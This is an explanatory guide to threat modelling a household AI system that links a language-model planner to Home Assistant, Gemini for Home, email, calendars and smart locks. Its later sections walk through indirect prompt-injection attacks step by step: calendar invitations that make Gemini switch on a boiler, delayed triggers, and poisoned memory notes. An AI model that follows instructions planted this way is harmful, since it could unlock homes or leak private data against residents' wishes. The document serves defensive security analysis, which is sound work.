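# Threat modelling and trust boundaries for a household AI system that combines local models, cloud providers and smart-home devices

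## The parts of a household AI system

A household AI system connects a language model (a program that produces text by predicting the next words) to a home's messages, microphones and devices. When a resident speaks or types an ordinary sentence, software turns it into commands for lights, heating, cameras or locks. Threat modelling means working out in advance what in the system deserves protection, what could harm it, and where protections would work.

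Two products supply most of the examples. Home Assistant is open-source home-automation software that people run on their own small computer. Gemini for Home is Google's assistant for speakers, displays, doorbells and cameras. Google launched it in October 2025 and then replaced the older Google Assistant with it on those devices, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) reported that Google was still improving an early-access version in November 2026.

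The examples use an invented house where two adults and a child live and a cleaner comes once a week. It has lights, a thermostat, a boiler switch, a front-door lock, a camera, motion sensors and a robot vacuum. It also has a laptop and a mini-PC, a small computer that sits in a cupboard, stays on all day and runs several programs. One is the hub (here, Home Assistant), which records the state of the devices and sends them commands. Another is a local model, meaning a model that runs on hardware in the home. A third is the message broker, a small server that passes messages between the hub and the devices.

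The planner is the language model and the software around it that turns a request into a series of commands. This family's planner also reads their email and calendar. The fallback is the planner's automatic switch to a cloud provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers, when the local model fails or has too much to do.

### From the microphone to the lock

One of the adults stands in the hall and says the wake word that activates the assistant, then says, "I'm leaving, lock up and turn the heating down."

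The first machine to act is a small speaker with a microphone, which Home Assistant calls a voice satellite. It holds a few moments of sound from the hall, and may only start a request and play back an answer. Early satellites could not detect the wake word, so they streamed audio to the hub all day; later ones run the detector on the device, according to Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024). SmartDomotica's *Home Assistant 2026.12* describes a preview feature in the December 2026 release that uses a larger model on the home server to check again whether someone said the wake word. A satellite that wakes by mistake therefore still sends some sound from the room to the server, though the server can then drop it.

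On the mini-PC, a speech-to-text program receives the recording and is allowed only to return a line of text. The text is then passed on without the voice. In *SmartEdge Assistant*, a student project that built a local voice assistant on top of Home Assistant, Hintermann and Homberger (2025) planned to attach the speaker's identity to each transcript, but dropped the idea because Home Assistant had no way to carry that extra data between its parts. A request does carry the identity of the device where it began. The planner therefore receives a sentence from the hall, with nothing to show whether a parent, the child or the cleaner spoke it. The software stages in Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* can also start from typed text, so the same sentence could come from the laptop.

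By default, Home Assistant compares the sentence with a list of commands before any language model receives it. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* gives the example of "Turn on the kitchen light", which simple matching can handle, and "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?", which goes to the AI. The request in the hall contains two wishes and names no device, so we assume that it fails to match and goes to the planner.

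The planner's software now assembles the context, which is all the text, sound and images that the model receives when it works out what to do next. The request is a small part of the context, which also holds standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the current state of some devices and the recent conversation. In this house it can also include email and calendar entries. The model needs the earlier conversation to interpret a follow-up such as "turn them on again". Gemini for Home sometimes mishandled such requests until Google corrected the problem in November 2026, according to Infobae. The model runs on the mini-PC unless the fallback has switched to a cloud provider, which then holds a copy of whatever the planner sent.

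The model's output is text, so to operate a device the planner needs a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. A tool in Home Assistant has a name, a list of the values it accepts, and usually a description of its use. For this request the model writes two calls, one for the front-door lock and one that sets the thermostat to a temperature, say 17 degrees. The model supplies the temperature because the adult did not give one. Home Assistant checks the values against the form that the tool declares, which catches a word where a number belongs but not a well-formed call that nobody wanted.

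One request may lead to several tool calls. In Home Assistant's sample code for developers, the software sends the context to the model, carries out any tool calls, adds their results to the context and sends it again, for up to ten rounds. Because the results become part of the model's input, the text of a calendar entry that the planner looks up in round one can affect the tool calls in round two.

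Each call goes to the hub, which holds the state and history of every connected device and can operate all of them. The planner can normally reach only the devices that the household chooses to expose to it. The hub locks the door by publishing a message to the broker, which uses a messaging protocol called MQTT. Every MQTT message has a topic, and the broker forwards the message to the devices subscribed to that topic. The broker is allowed to deliver messages for the whole house, but it cannot judge whether a command is sensible.

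At the end of the chain, the lock receives the message, runs its motor and reports its new state. The report goes back through the broker to the hub. The planner can use it to write a reply, which a text-to-speech program turns into audio for the satellite. If the planner writes its reply after the hub sends the command but before the lock reports back, it will announce that the door is locked even if the bolt has jammed.

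### Planners and fixed rules

Home automation existed long before planners did. A fixed automation rule consists of a trigger, often a condition, and an action. For example, a rule might lock the front door and set the thermostat to 17 when the last phone leaves the house, provided the door is shut. Someone writes every part of the rule in advance, so anyone who reads it can list everything it will do.

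A planner chooses its actions when a request arrives, based on text. This is useful where rules are awkward to write. Hintermann and Homberger sketch a conversation in which Alice says she is leaving and asks for all the lights to be turned off. The assistant replies that Bob is still home, so it has left the living-room lights on and turned off the others. This is a design sketch that assumes perfect understanding, not a measured result, but it shows how an assistant could account for Bob without anyone writing a rule about him. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* gives a similar example, in which the front door opens at night while everyone is home. It is hard to write a rule that decides for every family whether this is suspicious, but a language model might be able to.

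The same freedom makes a planner harder to predict. The fixed rule above can also go wrong, for example by locking out a resident who is in the garden when someone else leaves with the last phone, but it can only do damage through its two actions. A planner can use any of its tools, in any order and with any values they accept. If one of them can unlock the front door, any text in the context could lead the planner to unlock it, even text about the heating.

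Many people can add text to a planner's context, including the adults and the child. Droid Life's *Another Google Home Update Brings Exciting New Features* (2026) reported that Google opened Gemini for Home to children with supervised accounts in March 2026. The cleaner can speak within range of the satellite, anyone who knows the family's email address can send a message, and a plumber or a stranger can send a calendar invitation. In a system that runs on fixed rules, a stranger's email does nothing unless one of the rules responds to email. In a planner's context, the email appears alongside the resident's words, and the model processes both as text. Software can label which is which, but the label is also text, and the model may fail to act on it.

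Some designs combine the two. *AI agents for the smart home* includes a rule that runs whenever a new song starts, asks a language model whether the song is country music, and skips it if the answer is yes. The model only answers that question and the rule determines what happens next, so the worst a wrong answer can do is skip a song the listener wanted to hear. A household can also let a planner choose when to act but fix the actions in advance. Home Assistant can offer a language model a script, which is a saved list of steps without its own trigger, as a tool, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*. If the family writes a "leaving" script that locks the door and sets the temperature to 17 degrees, and offers only that script for those devices, the planner can't choose a different temperature, though it can still run the script at the wrong moment.

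Google's 2026 camera automations use a model as the trigger. The user describes an event in plain words, and a routine runs if Gemini judges that the camera has seen it. So "automation" in a product description can mean a routine triggered by either a fixed condition or a model's judgement.

### Where the models run

A household AI system may run its models in the cloud, at home, or both. The hub's location does not determine where the models run, because a hub in the home can take all its instructions from a model in a data centre.

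When the models run in the cloud, the recording or text leaves the house and a provider's computers interpret it. Hintermann and Homberger describe Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri as assistants of this type at the end of 2025. Gemini for Home, which took over from Google Assistant, probably belongs with them. It also does heavier work. Akella (2026), in *Empowering Service Providers and Hardware Partners with Gemini for Home*, writes that Gemini processes hours of sensor and video data to produce a daily summary for the household. Home Assistant users can also use cloud models by connecting ChatGPT or Claude to the hub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to AI models. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, Claude connects to the hub from the cloud even when the user types into the desktop application, so the hub must be accessible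 from the internet.

When the models run at home, speech and requests can stay on the family's own hardware. Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant* combines Whisper or Speech-to-Phrase, which turn speech into text, with Piper, which speaks the reply. Home Assistant's built-in command matching interprets the text, so this setup has no planner. To get one, the household can add a local language model, for example through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer. Larger models need expensive hardware. Even with local models, a camera or vacuum may still depend on its maker's online service.

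The mixture comes in several forms, and Home Assistant allowed all of the following in 2026.

- A household can let the hub match simple commands locally and send only the remainder to a model in the cloud.
- It can separate the two by wake word. In Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* (2025), "Okay Nabu" starts a fully local assistant and "Hey Jarvis" starts one that uses outside services.
- It can send the sound out and keep the planning in. Frenck (2026), in *2026.9*, the notes to Home Assistant's September release, announced a test of a new speech-to-text engine for the project's paid cloud service. The engine comes from an outside company, Soniox, and the service promises not to log, store or train on the audio.

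The example house has a different mixture, a local model with a cloud fallback. Software picks the route for each request, rather than the speaker as with two wake words, so the person in the hall may not notice which route was used. The mini-PC in the cupboard can process a sentence on Monday, and the same sentence can go to a cloud provider on Tuesday because the mini-PC is busy. A visitor can therefore learn very little from the "Home Assistant" label about where their words go, and would need to know the household's settings.

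### Terms for what can go wrong

An asset is anything the household doesn't want lost, exposed or altered. Examples include the locked state of the front door, a calendar entry that shows the house will be empty for a week, and heating in winter, when pipes can freeze.

A threat is a way an asset could be harmed, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a burglar might get the door open, or a planner might interpret "turn the heating down" as an order to switch off the boiler during a frost, which could damage the pipes.

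A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. For example, the transcript does not show who spoke, so a visitor in the hall can make requests with the same authority as a parent. The family can decide whether a spoken request from the hall is enough to unlock the door, even though it has no control over whether burglars exist.

Indirect prompt injection is a threat specific to systems that use language models. An attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never speaks or types to the model. Suppose a stranger sends one of the adults a calendar invitation with an instruction about the front door in its description. When the adult later asks what is on tomorrow, the planner fetches the calendar and the description enters the context. The model may then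 produce a tool call for the lock, although the adult asked only about appointments.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that different parties control, or that hold different permissions. The invitation crosses one when a stranger's words enter the planner's context. If the fallback is active, the adult's question and the calendar entry cross another when they are sent to the cloud provider. The tool call crosses a third when it becomes a command to the lock, because the model can only write text, while the hub can open the door. A transcript that passes between two programs on the mini-PC crosses no trust boundary if both programs belong to the same household and run with identical permissions.

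## How to map components and trust boundaries

Following a single request revealed the three trust boundaries that the stranger's calendar invitation crossed. To find the rest, a household has to go through the whole system in order. *Threat Modeling*, written by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft in 2006, describes a method of breaking a system into parts, working out how each part could fail, reducing the risk, and repeating until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a household, this takes six steps.

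1. List the assets.
2. List the components, with the owner, credentials and permissions of each.
3. Draw the data flows between them.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the owner, the permissions or the authorship of the content changes.
5. List the people who might cause harm.
6. Ask what can fail at each crossing.

Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, advises teams to set aside at least two hours and invite people with varied backgrounds. In a household, that means including the adult who did not set up the hub.

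### Assets and components

*AegisMCP* (2025), which proposes a detector for attacks in homes where a language model runs the devices, lists three kinds of assets: the safety of devices such as locks and cameras, private data such as camera snapshots, and the integrity of the catalogue of tools. A household could easily forget the catalogue, but anyone who adds a tool to it can give the planner an ability that no resident chose. The family in the example house would also list working heat in winter, knowledge of when the house is empty, recordings of the child's voice, and the passwords on the mini-PC.

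Next to each component, the family writes who owns it, what credentials it holds and what it is allowed to do. An owner here is anyone who can change how the component behaves. If a camera's maker can install new software on it, the maker is listed as an owner along with the family that bought it. A credential is anything, such as a password, that a component uses to prove its identity to another component.

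The hub holds the login for the message broker and can operate every connected device. The planner's software holds logins for email, the calendar and the hub, and a key for the cloud provider's service. The local model holds no credentials, so a family that wants to limit what the model can do must limit the software around it.

The cleaner's phone belongs on the list as well if it has the Wi-Fi password, even though it has no job in the system.

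### Data flows and boundaries

A data-flow diagram uses five main symbols. Rectangles stand for the people and outside services that send or receive data, circles for running programs, and pairs of parallel lines for stored data. Arrows show data moving, and a dotted line marks a trust boundary. In the example house, the residents, the cleaner and everyone who can email the family are rectangles. The planner, the hub and the broker are circles. The calendar and the hub's record of device states are stored data.

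Hernan and colleagues give some rules for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs a writer and a reader. If the diagram shows nobody looking at the camera's recordings, a reader is missing, possibly the manufacturer's support staff. Data also has to pass through a program. A stranger's invitation, for example, reaches the family's calendar through a mail service that accepts it and a calendar program that adds it, perhaps before any adult has seen it. Once the calendar program is on the diagram, the family can check whether it has a setting to stop this. Similar parts behind the same boundary can share a symbol, so nine identical light bulbs need only one.

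Another rule is not to rely on the software on the far side of a boundary. In the worked example, salespeople send figures from laptops to a company server, and the first drawing shows the company's own program on each laptop. The corrected drawing replaces the laptop and its program with a plain rectangle, because an attacker with a laptop can send the server anything without using the company's program. The same applies to a phone app that hides the "unlock" button from a child's account. If only the app enforces the restriction, another program can still send the hub an unlock request.

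Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. A Microsoft (2009) walkthrough draws them as dotted lines where different people are in control, which identifies changes of owner. Microsoft's current guidance puts them between areas with different levels of trust, including separate programs on one computer, which identifies many changes of permission. Both methods can miss the boundary around a calendar entry, because the entry is in the family's own account and the planner has permission to read it, even though a stranger may have written the description. Step four therefore includes authorship. *SoK* (2026), which maps the attack surface of AI agents, also draws a boundary here, and treats emails and web pages as hostile when they enter a model's context.

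### The people who might cause harm

For each person on this list, the family should write down what that person can already do without breaking into anything.

A stranger can send an email or an invitation, or publish a web page that the planner may later read, without coming near the house. An acquaintance can do the same, but also knows more, such as when the family goes on holiday, and may still have the Wi-Fi password from an old visit. A guest, such as the weekly cleaner, can speak to the satellite and may have a phone on the network. A thief may want the door open, or may already be inside and steal the laptop or the mini-PC, along with the credentials on it.

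Residents belong on the list too. Hernan and colleagues warn that attackers may be insiders with legitimate access, and one adult can use a home system to watch or control another. Residents can also cause harm without meaning to. Kulkarni, Mylonas and Vidalis (2026), in *P3CRID*, describe a child who ordered an expensive dollhouse through a voice assistant without her parents' knowledge.

A provider (a cloud provider or device maker) can misuse household data or lose control of it. Kulkarni and colleagues describe how attackers reached the Verkada platform through a misconfigured support server in March 2021 and viewed footage from its cameras. The last entry is a compromised device, whose software someone else now controls. A person on another continent can use a hijacked robot vacuum to send commands from inside the home.

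### Six kinds of failure

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of failure, named after their initials. Each is the loss of a property that the household wants.

| Failure | Property lost | Example in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | Authentication | A program on the Wi-Fi connects to the broker as the hall motion sensor and reports that nobody is there. |
| Tampering: changing data without permission | Integrity | A guest at the open laptop edits the "leaving" script so that it no longer locks the door. |
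| Repudiation: doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | The child turns off the heating by voice and denies it. The hub's log shows only that the planner made the call. |
| Information disclosure: revealing data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | The planner reads out an adult's medical appointment while the cleaner is in the room. |
| Denial of service: making something unavailable | Availability | A faulty device floods the broker with messages, and the command to lock the door never arrives. |
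| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that nobody granted | Authorisation | A stranger who can only send invitations uses one to make the planner unlock the front door. |

The failures to check for depend on the part of the diagram. Hernan and colleagues check data flows and stored data for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They check people and outside services for spoofing and repudiation, and programs for all five of these plus elevation of privilege. The arrow that carries a lock command from the hub to the broker therefore needs three checks, and the planner, which is a program, needs six.

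Microsoft's guidance recommends stating in each entry who acts, what must already be true, what that person does and what follows. For the invitation, the entry could read: "A stranger who knows an adult's email address sends an invitation with instructions in it. The planner can read the calendar and operate the lock. When the adult asks about tomorrow, the planner unlocks the front door and nobody notices." The second sentence is the most useful to the family because it contains the two things they can change. They will need to rank the finished list, since they can't work on every threat at once.

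Hernan and colleagues admit a weakness in applying a checklist part by part. They cannot show that individually safe parts stay safe when joined, and they observe that threats often appear only then. In the example house, it is normal for the mailbox to accept email from anyone and for the lock to obey the hub. But the planner connects the two, so a stranger's email can now affect the door. Microsoft's guidance likewise warns that STRIDE does not replace thinking like an attacker.

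*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh letter, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The extra letter may help a reviewer who would otherwise forget these attacks. But the invitation already fits under elevation of privilege, and the new category does not identify which text the family should worry about or which devices that text could reach.

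### Privacy needs its own list

STRIDE has only one category for leaked information, which is too little for a house with microphones and cameras. LINDDUN, a framework from KU Leuven, divides privacy threats into seven types. The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* calls LINDDUN by far the most widely known framework of its kind, and notes that most companies think mainly of two of the types, data disclosure and non-compliance.

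All seven LINDDUN privacy threats can arise when the fallback sends requests to a cloud provider. Linking means connecting separate pieces of data, for example when the provider combines a month of requests into a picture of the family's week. Identifying means working out whose data it is, perhaps from a name in a calendar entry. Non-repudiation is a protection in STRIDE but a threat here, because a stored recording can leave the cleaner unable to deny a private remark. Detecting means learning something from whether data is present. Someone who sees that the house has sent no requests for a week can guess that the family is away, even if they could never read the earlier requests.

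Data disclosure covers collecting or sharing more data than necessary, such as sending the whole calendar to answer a question about Tuesday. Unawareness and unintervenability mean people do not know what happens to their data or cannot influence it. The cleaner, for example, may not know that the fallback exists and has no way to delete what it sent. Non-compliance means handling data in ways that break the law or accepted standards, such as keeping recordings of a child without the required consent.

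Checking every arrow against all seven types is slow, but many can be ruled out quickly. *Question 2*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example in which medical samples are sent to a technician. It keeps only linking, because sending a sample to a technician who works on a particular disease could connect the sample with that disease. It also records why each of the other types does not apply. A household should record its reasons too, because one such as "this data never leaves the mini-PC" stops being true when someone turns on the fallback.

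In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) argue that the original LINDDUN framework does not fully cover generative AI. They used it to analyse a chatbot that answers employees' questions, found 127 privacy threats, and combined the results with a review of research papers. Their version changes three of the seven threat types and adds 100 examples. They then applied it to an assistant made of several AI agents, and three academic experts and two privacy experts from industry checked the results.

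The planner closely fits a category they call agent-to-system leakage, in which an agent exposes a user's files or conversations to outside tools or other agents through a malfunction, poor design or manipulation. They also point out that a model's output is hard to predict, so nobody can list in advance exactly what it will disclose. The arrow from the planner to the cloud provider on the family's diagram should therefore be labelled "anything in the context", even if the family expects to send only the question.

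### Two methods made for smart homes

Kulkarni and colleagues designed P3CRID for homeowners. The owner lists the assets, then the routes an attacker could take to each one. The routes are physical access, manufacturers' cloud services, phone and web apps, the router, integrations (software that links devices or services), vulnerable devices, and devices with their own mobile connection. The owner then lists the weaknesses on each route and records the threat, its impact and the possible protections for each weakness.

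The method also records who can apply each protection. In the first of two example homes, a plug, a lamp and a thermostat connect to their makers' clouds, and the owner can't fix any of the weaknesses listed for those clouds. The second home uses only Bluetooth, which removes the route through the cloud. The router stays on the list because a badly made device might still join the Wi-Fi on its own.

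To test the method, the researchers interviewed 12 cybersecurity professionals in the UK in November and December 2025. They explained the method, asked the interviewees to imagine themselves in a sample home and look for threats, and showed them a threat model made with the method. All 12 agreed that it missed no current smart-home threat. This is weak evidence that the method works for a family, because the study included no ordinary householders and did not measure whether people find more threats with the method than without it. Some interviewees doubted that non-technical owners could use it, and Kulkarni and colleagues say that the evaluation is not generalisable.

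Neither home in the worked examples contains a language model. The method covers malicious calendar entries and emails, but groups them with message brokers and downloaded code under "integrations". It advises caution before connecting a voice assistant to email or a calendar. A row for the example house might read "boiler switch, integrations, prompt injection". That is correct, but it doesn't show which text could carry the malicious instruction, who could have written it, or that the same text could also affect the front door. The row is therefore of little help if the family wants to keep the calendar connected.

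*A Threat Model for Extensible Smart Home Gateways* (Corno and Mannella, 2022) starts with threats inside the hub. Hubs such as Home Assistant accept plug-ins, often written by outside programmers, that add support for a device or service. The paper lists eleven ways a malicious or faulty plug-in could cause harm. It could steal or alter data; delay, disable or damage a device; pose as another component; gain extra permissions; or act without leaving a trace.

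The list depends on scope, which means the data and devices that a plug-in declares and accesses in the approved way. A lamp plug-in may switch its lamp, but reading another plug-in's password is outside its scope.

Corno and Mannella tested the model by writing three plug-ins for Home Assistant: a pretend switch that held a secret value and two pretend lights that attacked it. The lights read and changed the secret and flipped the switch, and the platform could not tell which plug-in was responsible. The paper's table lists eight of the eleven threats as demonstrated, but its discussion describes one of them, acting without a trace, as not found. The researchers used no physical devices and did not demonstrate delays, physical damage or extra permissions. The working attacks are still better evidence than interviews, and they showed that Home Assistant did not firmly isolate plug-ins of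 this kind in 2022, though it may have changed since.

A planner can cause harm without exceeding its scope. The family has allowed it to read the calendar and operate the lock, so it stays within its scope and uses the approved interface even when it unlocks the door because of a stranger's calendar invitation. The closest of the eleven threats is a third party controlling a device in the user's place. But Corno and Mannella look for the cause in the plug-in's code, and a review of the planner's code might find nothing wrong because the cause is in the invitation.

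### Who could have written the context, and what it can trigger

With either method, the family also needs to record everyone who could have written each item in the planner's context and every action the context as a whole can trigger.

| Item in the context | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The planner's developers and the adult who set it up |
| Tool descriptions | The hub's developers and the authors of plug-ins |
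| Device names and states | The adults, device makers and anyone who controls a device |
| Spoken request | Anyone within range of the satellite, including a voice on television |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address |
| Calendar entry | The adults and anyone who can send an invitation |
| Recent conversation | All of the above, because earlier replies may repeat their words |

The right-hand column has to include unlikely authors. The two adults write most of the family's calendar entries, but an attacker needs to add only one.

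The planner's actions can go in a single list, because any item in the context may influence any tool call. In the example house, the planner can lock and unlock the door, change the thermostat, switch the boiler and lights on and off, start the vacuum and use the camera. Actions that only retrieve or disclose information are easy to overlook. The planner can look up more messages, which brings more outsiders' text into the context. It can also read private information aloud and send the context to a cloud provider through the fallback.

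By comparing the two lists, the family can see that anyone who knows their email address may be able to get the front door unlocked. They can prevent this by removing the planner's access to both email and the calendar, or by removing the unlock tool. They can also add a policy check, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses tool calls according to fixed rules.

The list of actions depends on how the planner connects to the hub. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) avoided Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models because it was very limited and excluded administrative tasks. The paper instead used the hub's general programming interface to simulate a privileged user's access, and kept critical devices out of the test home. Two houses with the same hub, model and devices could therefore have very different lists, so the family has to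 check its own settings.

*SoK* recommends treating a language model as an untrusted code generator, whose output other software must check before it runs. This check matters even if every author in the table is a resident, because the model can misunderstand an honest request.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs AI agents on people's own machines, offers a useful way to write down such checks. It places a boundary wherever a type of untrusted data meets a type of privileged operation. Each boundary gets a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of text is safe to place in trusted instructions or whether an action stays within its limits. For the front door, the family could ask, "Did a resident confirm this unlock request outside the conversation?"

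### Several boundaries in one cupboard

The steps produce six boundaries in the example house, and three of them run through the mini-PC if the planner's software runs there too. An invitation crosses the content boundary when the planner reads it, and a tool call crosses the action boundary when the hub turns it into a command. An add-on program that tries to read the planner's stored passwords crosses the host boundary. All of this data can stay on the mini-PC, but it comes from different authors, and the programs have different permissions.

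Whether such a boundary holds depends on the software. Microsoft's guidance lists separate programs, containers and virtual machines as places to draw one. A container runs a program with some separation from the rest of the computer. Corno and Mannella explain that Home Assistant runs its add-ons in containers, while the plug-ins they attacked ran together inside the hub's core software. A family could draw a boundary between two of those plug-ins on its diagram, but nothing enforced it in the 2022 tests.

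Being on the home network is not enough reason to trust a device, although people often draw a single trust boundary around the whole house. A device's network address shows where it has connected, but not who controls it or what it should be allowed to do. In the example house, the network may include the child's tablet, the cleaner's phone and a vacuum that accepts updates from its maker. Kulkarni and colleagues note that smart-home devices typically share one network, so an intruder who takes over one device may reach the others with few barriers. They also cite smart plugs that sent the Wi-Fi password unencrypted.

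A large boundary is especially risky if people stop checking what happens inside it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare study, draws eight boundaries and assumes that data flows within each are secure. If a single boundary surrounded the whole house, the same assumption would treat a message from the vacuum to the lock as secure. Hernan and colleagues would examine the exposed crossings first but still give some attention to flows inside a boundary, since the boundary may be in the wrong place and circumstances change. Kulkarni and colleagues go further and recommend protecting each device separately and checking its identity before giving it access.

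In the table, "household" means the adults who manage the system. Control is often shared or incomplete, especially where a device maker can update its products.

| Boundary | What crosses | Who controls each side | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Emails, invitations and web pages entering the context | Anyone who can send or publish text; the household | A stranger's text makes the planner unlock the front door at night. |
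| Room | Speech, sound and images from the home | Anyone near a microphone or camera; the household | A visitor opens the door by voice, or the system records a private conversation. |
| Action | Tool calls that become device commands | The model, under the influence of anyone who wrote part of the context; the household, through the hub | The hub switches off the boiler during a frost, or opens the door when no resident asked. |
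| Host | Programs, files and logins on the laptop and mini-PC | Anyone who can use the machine or whose software runs on it; the household | An intruder copies the stored credentials and takes control of the whole system. |
| Cloud | Requests and household data going out; answers and tool calls coming back | The household; the cloud provider | An outsider learns when the house is empty, or a manipulated answer operates the lock. |
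| Device | Commands, state reports and software updates | The household, through the hub; device makers and anyone who controls a device on the network | A hijacked device opens the door, or the lock reports that it is closed when it is open. |

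## Emails, invitations and web pages that reach the planner

More strangers can reach the example house through the content boundary than through any other, and the family can't stop people from writing to them. Protection therefore depends on how the planner treats what it reads and on what it can do afterwards.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

The model receives everything in the planner's context as one sequence of text, and any part of it can affect what the model writes next. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse".

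Databases once had a similar problem. Websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name, so an attacker could type a "name" that contained a command, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the command first and sends the name separately, so the database can only treat it as a name. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), nobody has found an equivalent for language models because English, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from values. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither careful prompting nor extra training reliably creates one.

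Instructions are hard to separate from information in ordinary family email. If the school writes, "Please send a packed lunch on Friday," the planner should pass that instruction on to the parents. If an adult says, "Deal with the email from the boiler engineer," the planner should carry out some of what the email asks. It therefore can't ignore every instruction in an email, and the model has to judge each time whose wishes a sentence expresses and how much they count. The model will sometimes judge wrongly, and an attacker can try many wordings to find one that it misjudges.

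### The calendar-invitation attacks

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the best-known demonstration of an attack on a real home assistant. The researchers attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices. The attacker needed a laptop and the victim's email address, and hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject of an email or the name of a shared file. The paper describes 14 attack scenarios in five classes.

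| Class | What the injected text affects | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Offensive speech, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information saved for later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Tools of a different agent | Opening a window, switching on a boiler, controlling lights |
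| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video through Zoom, stealing meeting titles, stealing email subjects, spreading a worm |

The evidence for the 14 varies in strength. For disinformation, the paper relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration. It presents phishing and the worm, which would email itself to the victim's contacts, as extensions of attacks that the researchers had carried out. The attacks on the window and the boiler are the most relevant to a household, and the researchers recorded them on video.

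These attacks crossed from one agent to another. An agent here is a language model with its own tools and job. Gemini used one agent for the calendar and another for Google Home. A main model, the orchestrator, planned the work and called on the other agents.

1. The attacker sent an invitation, and it appeared in the victim's calendar.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The orchestrator called the calendar agent, which returned the list of events, including the attacker's title.
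4. The title was now in the orchestrator's context. It contained an instruction to operate the boiler later in the conversation.
5. The victim thanked Gemini. The orchestrator then called the Google Home agent, which switched on the boiler.

Google had already isolated the agents from each other in two ways. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's context stayed private, so the orchestrator received only its output. Both restrictions worked as designed during the attack. The calendar agent never contacted the Google Home agent. It returned a list of events to the orchestrator, which then started the Google Home agent. The isolation did not help because the orchestrator both read the calendar agent's output and commanded the agent that controlled the house's devices. A family that splits its planner into a "calendar helper" and a "heating helper" would have the same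 weakness if one model reads the first helper's output and sends commands to the second.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's main changes in response were to require users to confirm more sensitive actions, including device control; to handle suspicious links more strictly; and to add classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said in a statement that its staff re-ran the paper's scenarios with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but it gave no success rates there, so outsiders can't tell how often a new variation would get through.

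In June 2026 the security company SafeBreach, Yair's employer, published a follow-up showing that notifications could again lead Gemini to operate home devices despite the new safeguards (reported in SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*). SafeBreach had reported the flaw in August 2025, and Google mitigated it in November 2025.

The family can limit which invitations Google Calendar adds. It can add them from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the email. The strictest setting keeps a stranger's invitation off the calendar, but the email that carried it still arrives in the inbox. The middle setting doesn't block invitations from a former friend or a colleague, and Nassi and colleagues point out that someone the victim knows may have the strongest motive to learn where they are or get into their home.

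They also expect two variants that need less from the attacker or the victim. Some software runs a model on each message as it arrives, for example to summarise notifications, so an attack could start before anyone asks a question. An attacker could also put instructions in a public listing, such as a restaurant's name on a map, for any assistant to read. In the example house, a search for somewhere to eat could then bring those instructions into the same context as the front-door controls.

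### Delayed triggers and poisoned memory

The boiler came on when the victim said thank you, after Gemini had read the calendar. This is a delayed trigger, in which the injected text specifies a later event that should set off the action. The delay hides the attack from a safeguard that checks only the step in which the planner reads the calendar, because no suspicious tool call happens there. The action also comes straight after the resident's own words, so a log that shows only the last request and the resulting command makes it look as if the resident asked for it.

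To catch a delayed trigger, the software around the model has to record that text from outsiders has entered the conversation, and keep that record until the conversation ends. A check on the lock can then use the record ten minutes later, when the resident is talking about something else.

Memory poisoning can delay an attack's effect until a later conversation. Many assistants keep notes about their users, such as food preferences or the children's names, and add them to the context of later conversations. If an injected instruction makes the assistant save a false note, the note remains after the family deletes the email. Suppose it reads, "The family likes the front door unlocked at five." A month later, nothing about the note suggests that a stranger wrote it, and the planner treats it, like the other notes, as the family's own wish.

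In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent ordinary tasks in a test environment and counted how often the attacker's goal was achieved. With no defence added to the agent, poisoned memory succeeded in 63.9% of cases, compared with 20.5% for instructions in a web page, email or document. The memory tests began with the bad note already in place and did not measure how hard it is to plant, so the higher figure does not show that memory poisoning is the more likely attack. The results suggest that this agent followed instructions in its own memory more readily than those in outside text.

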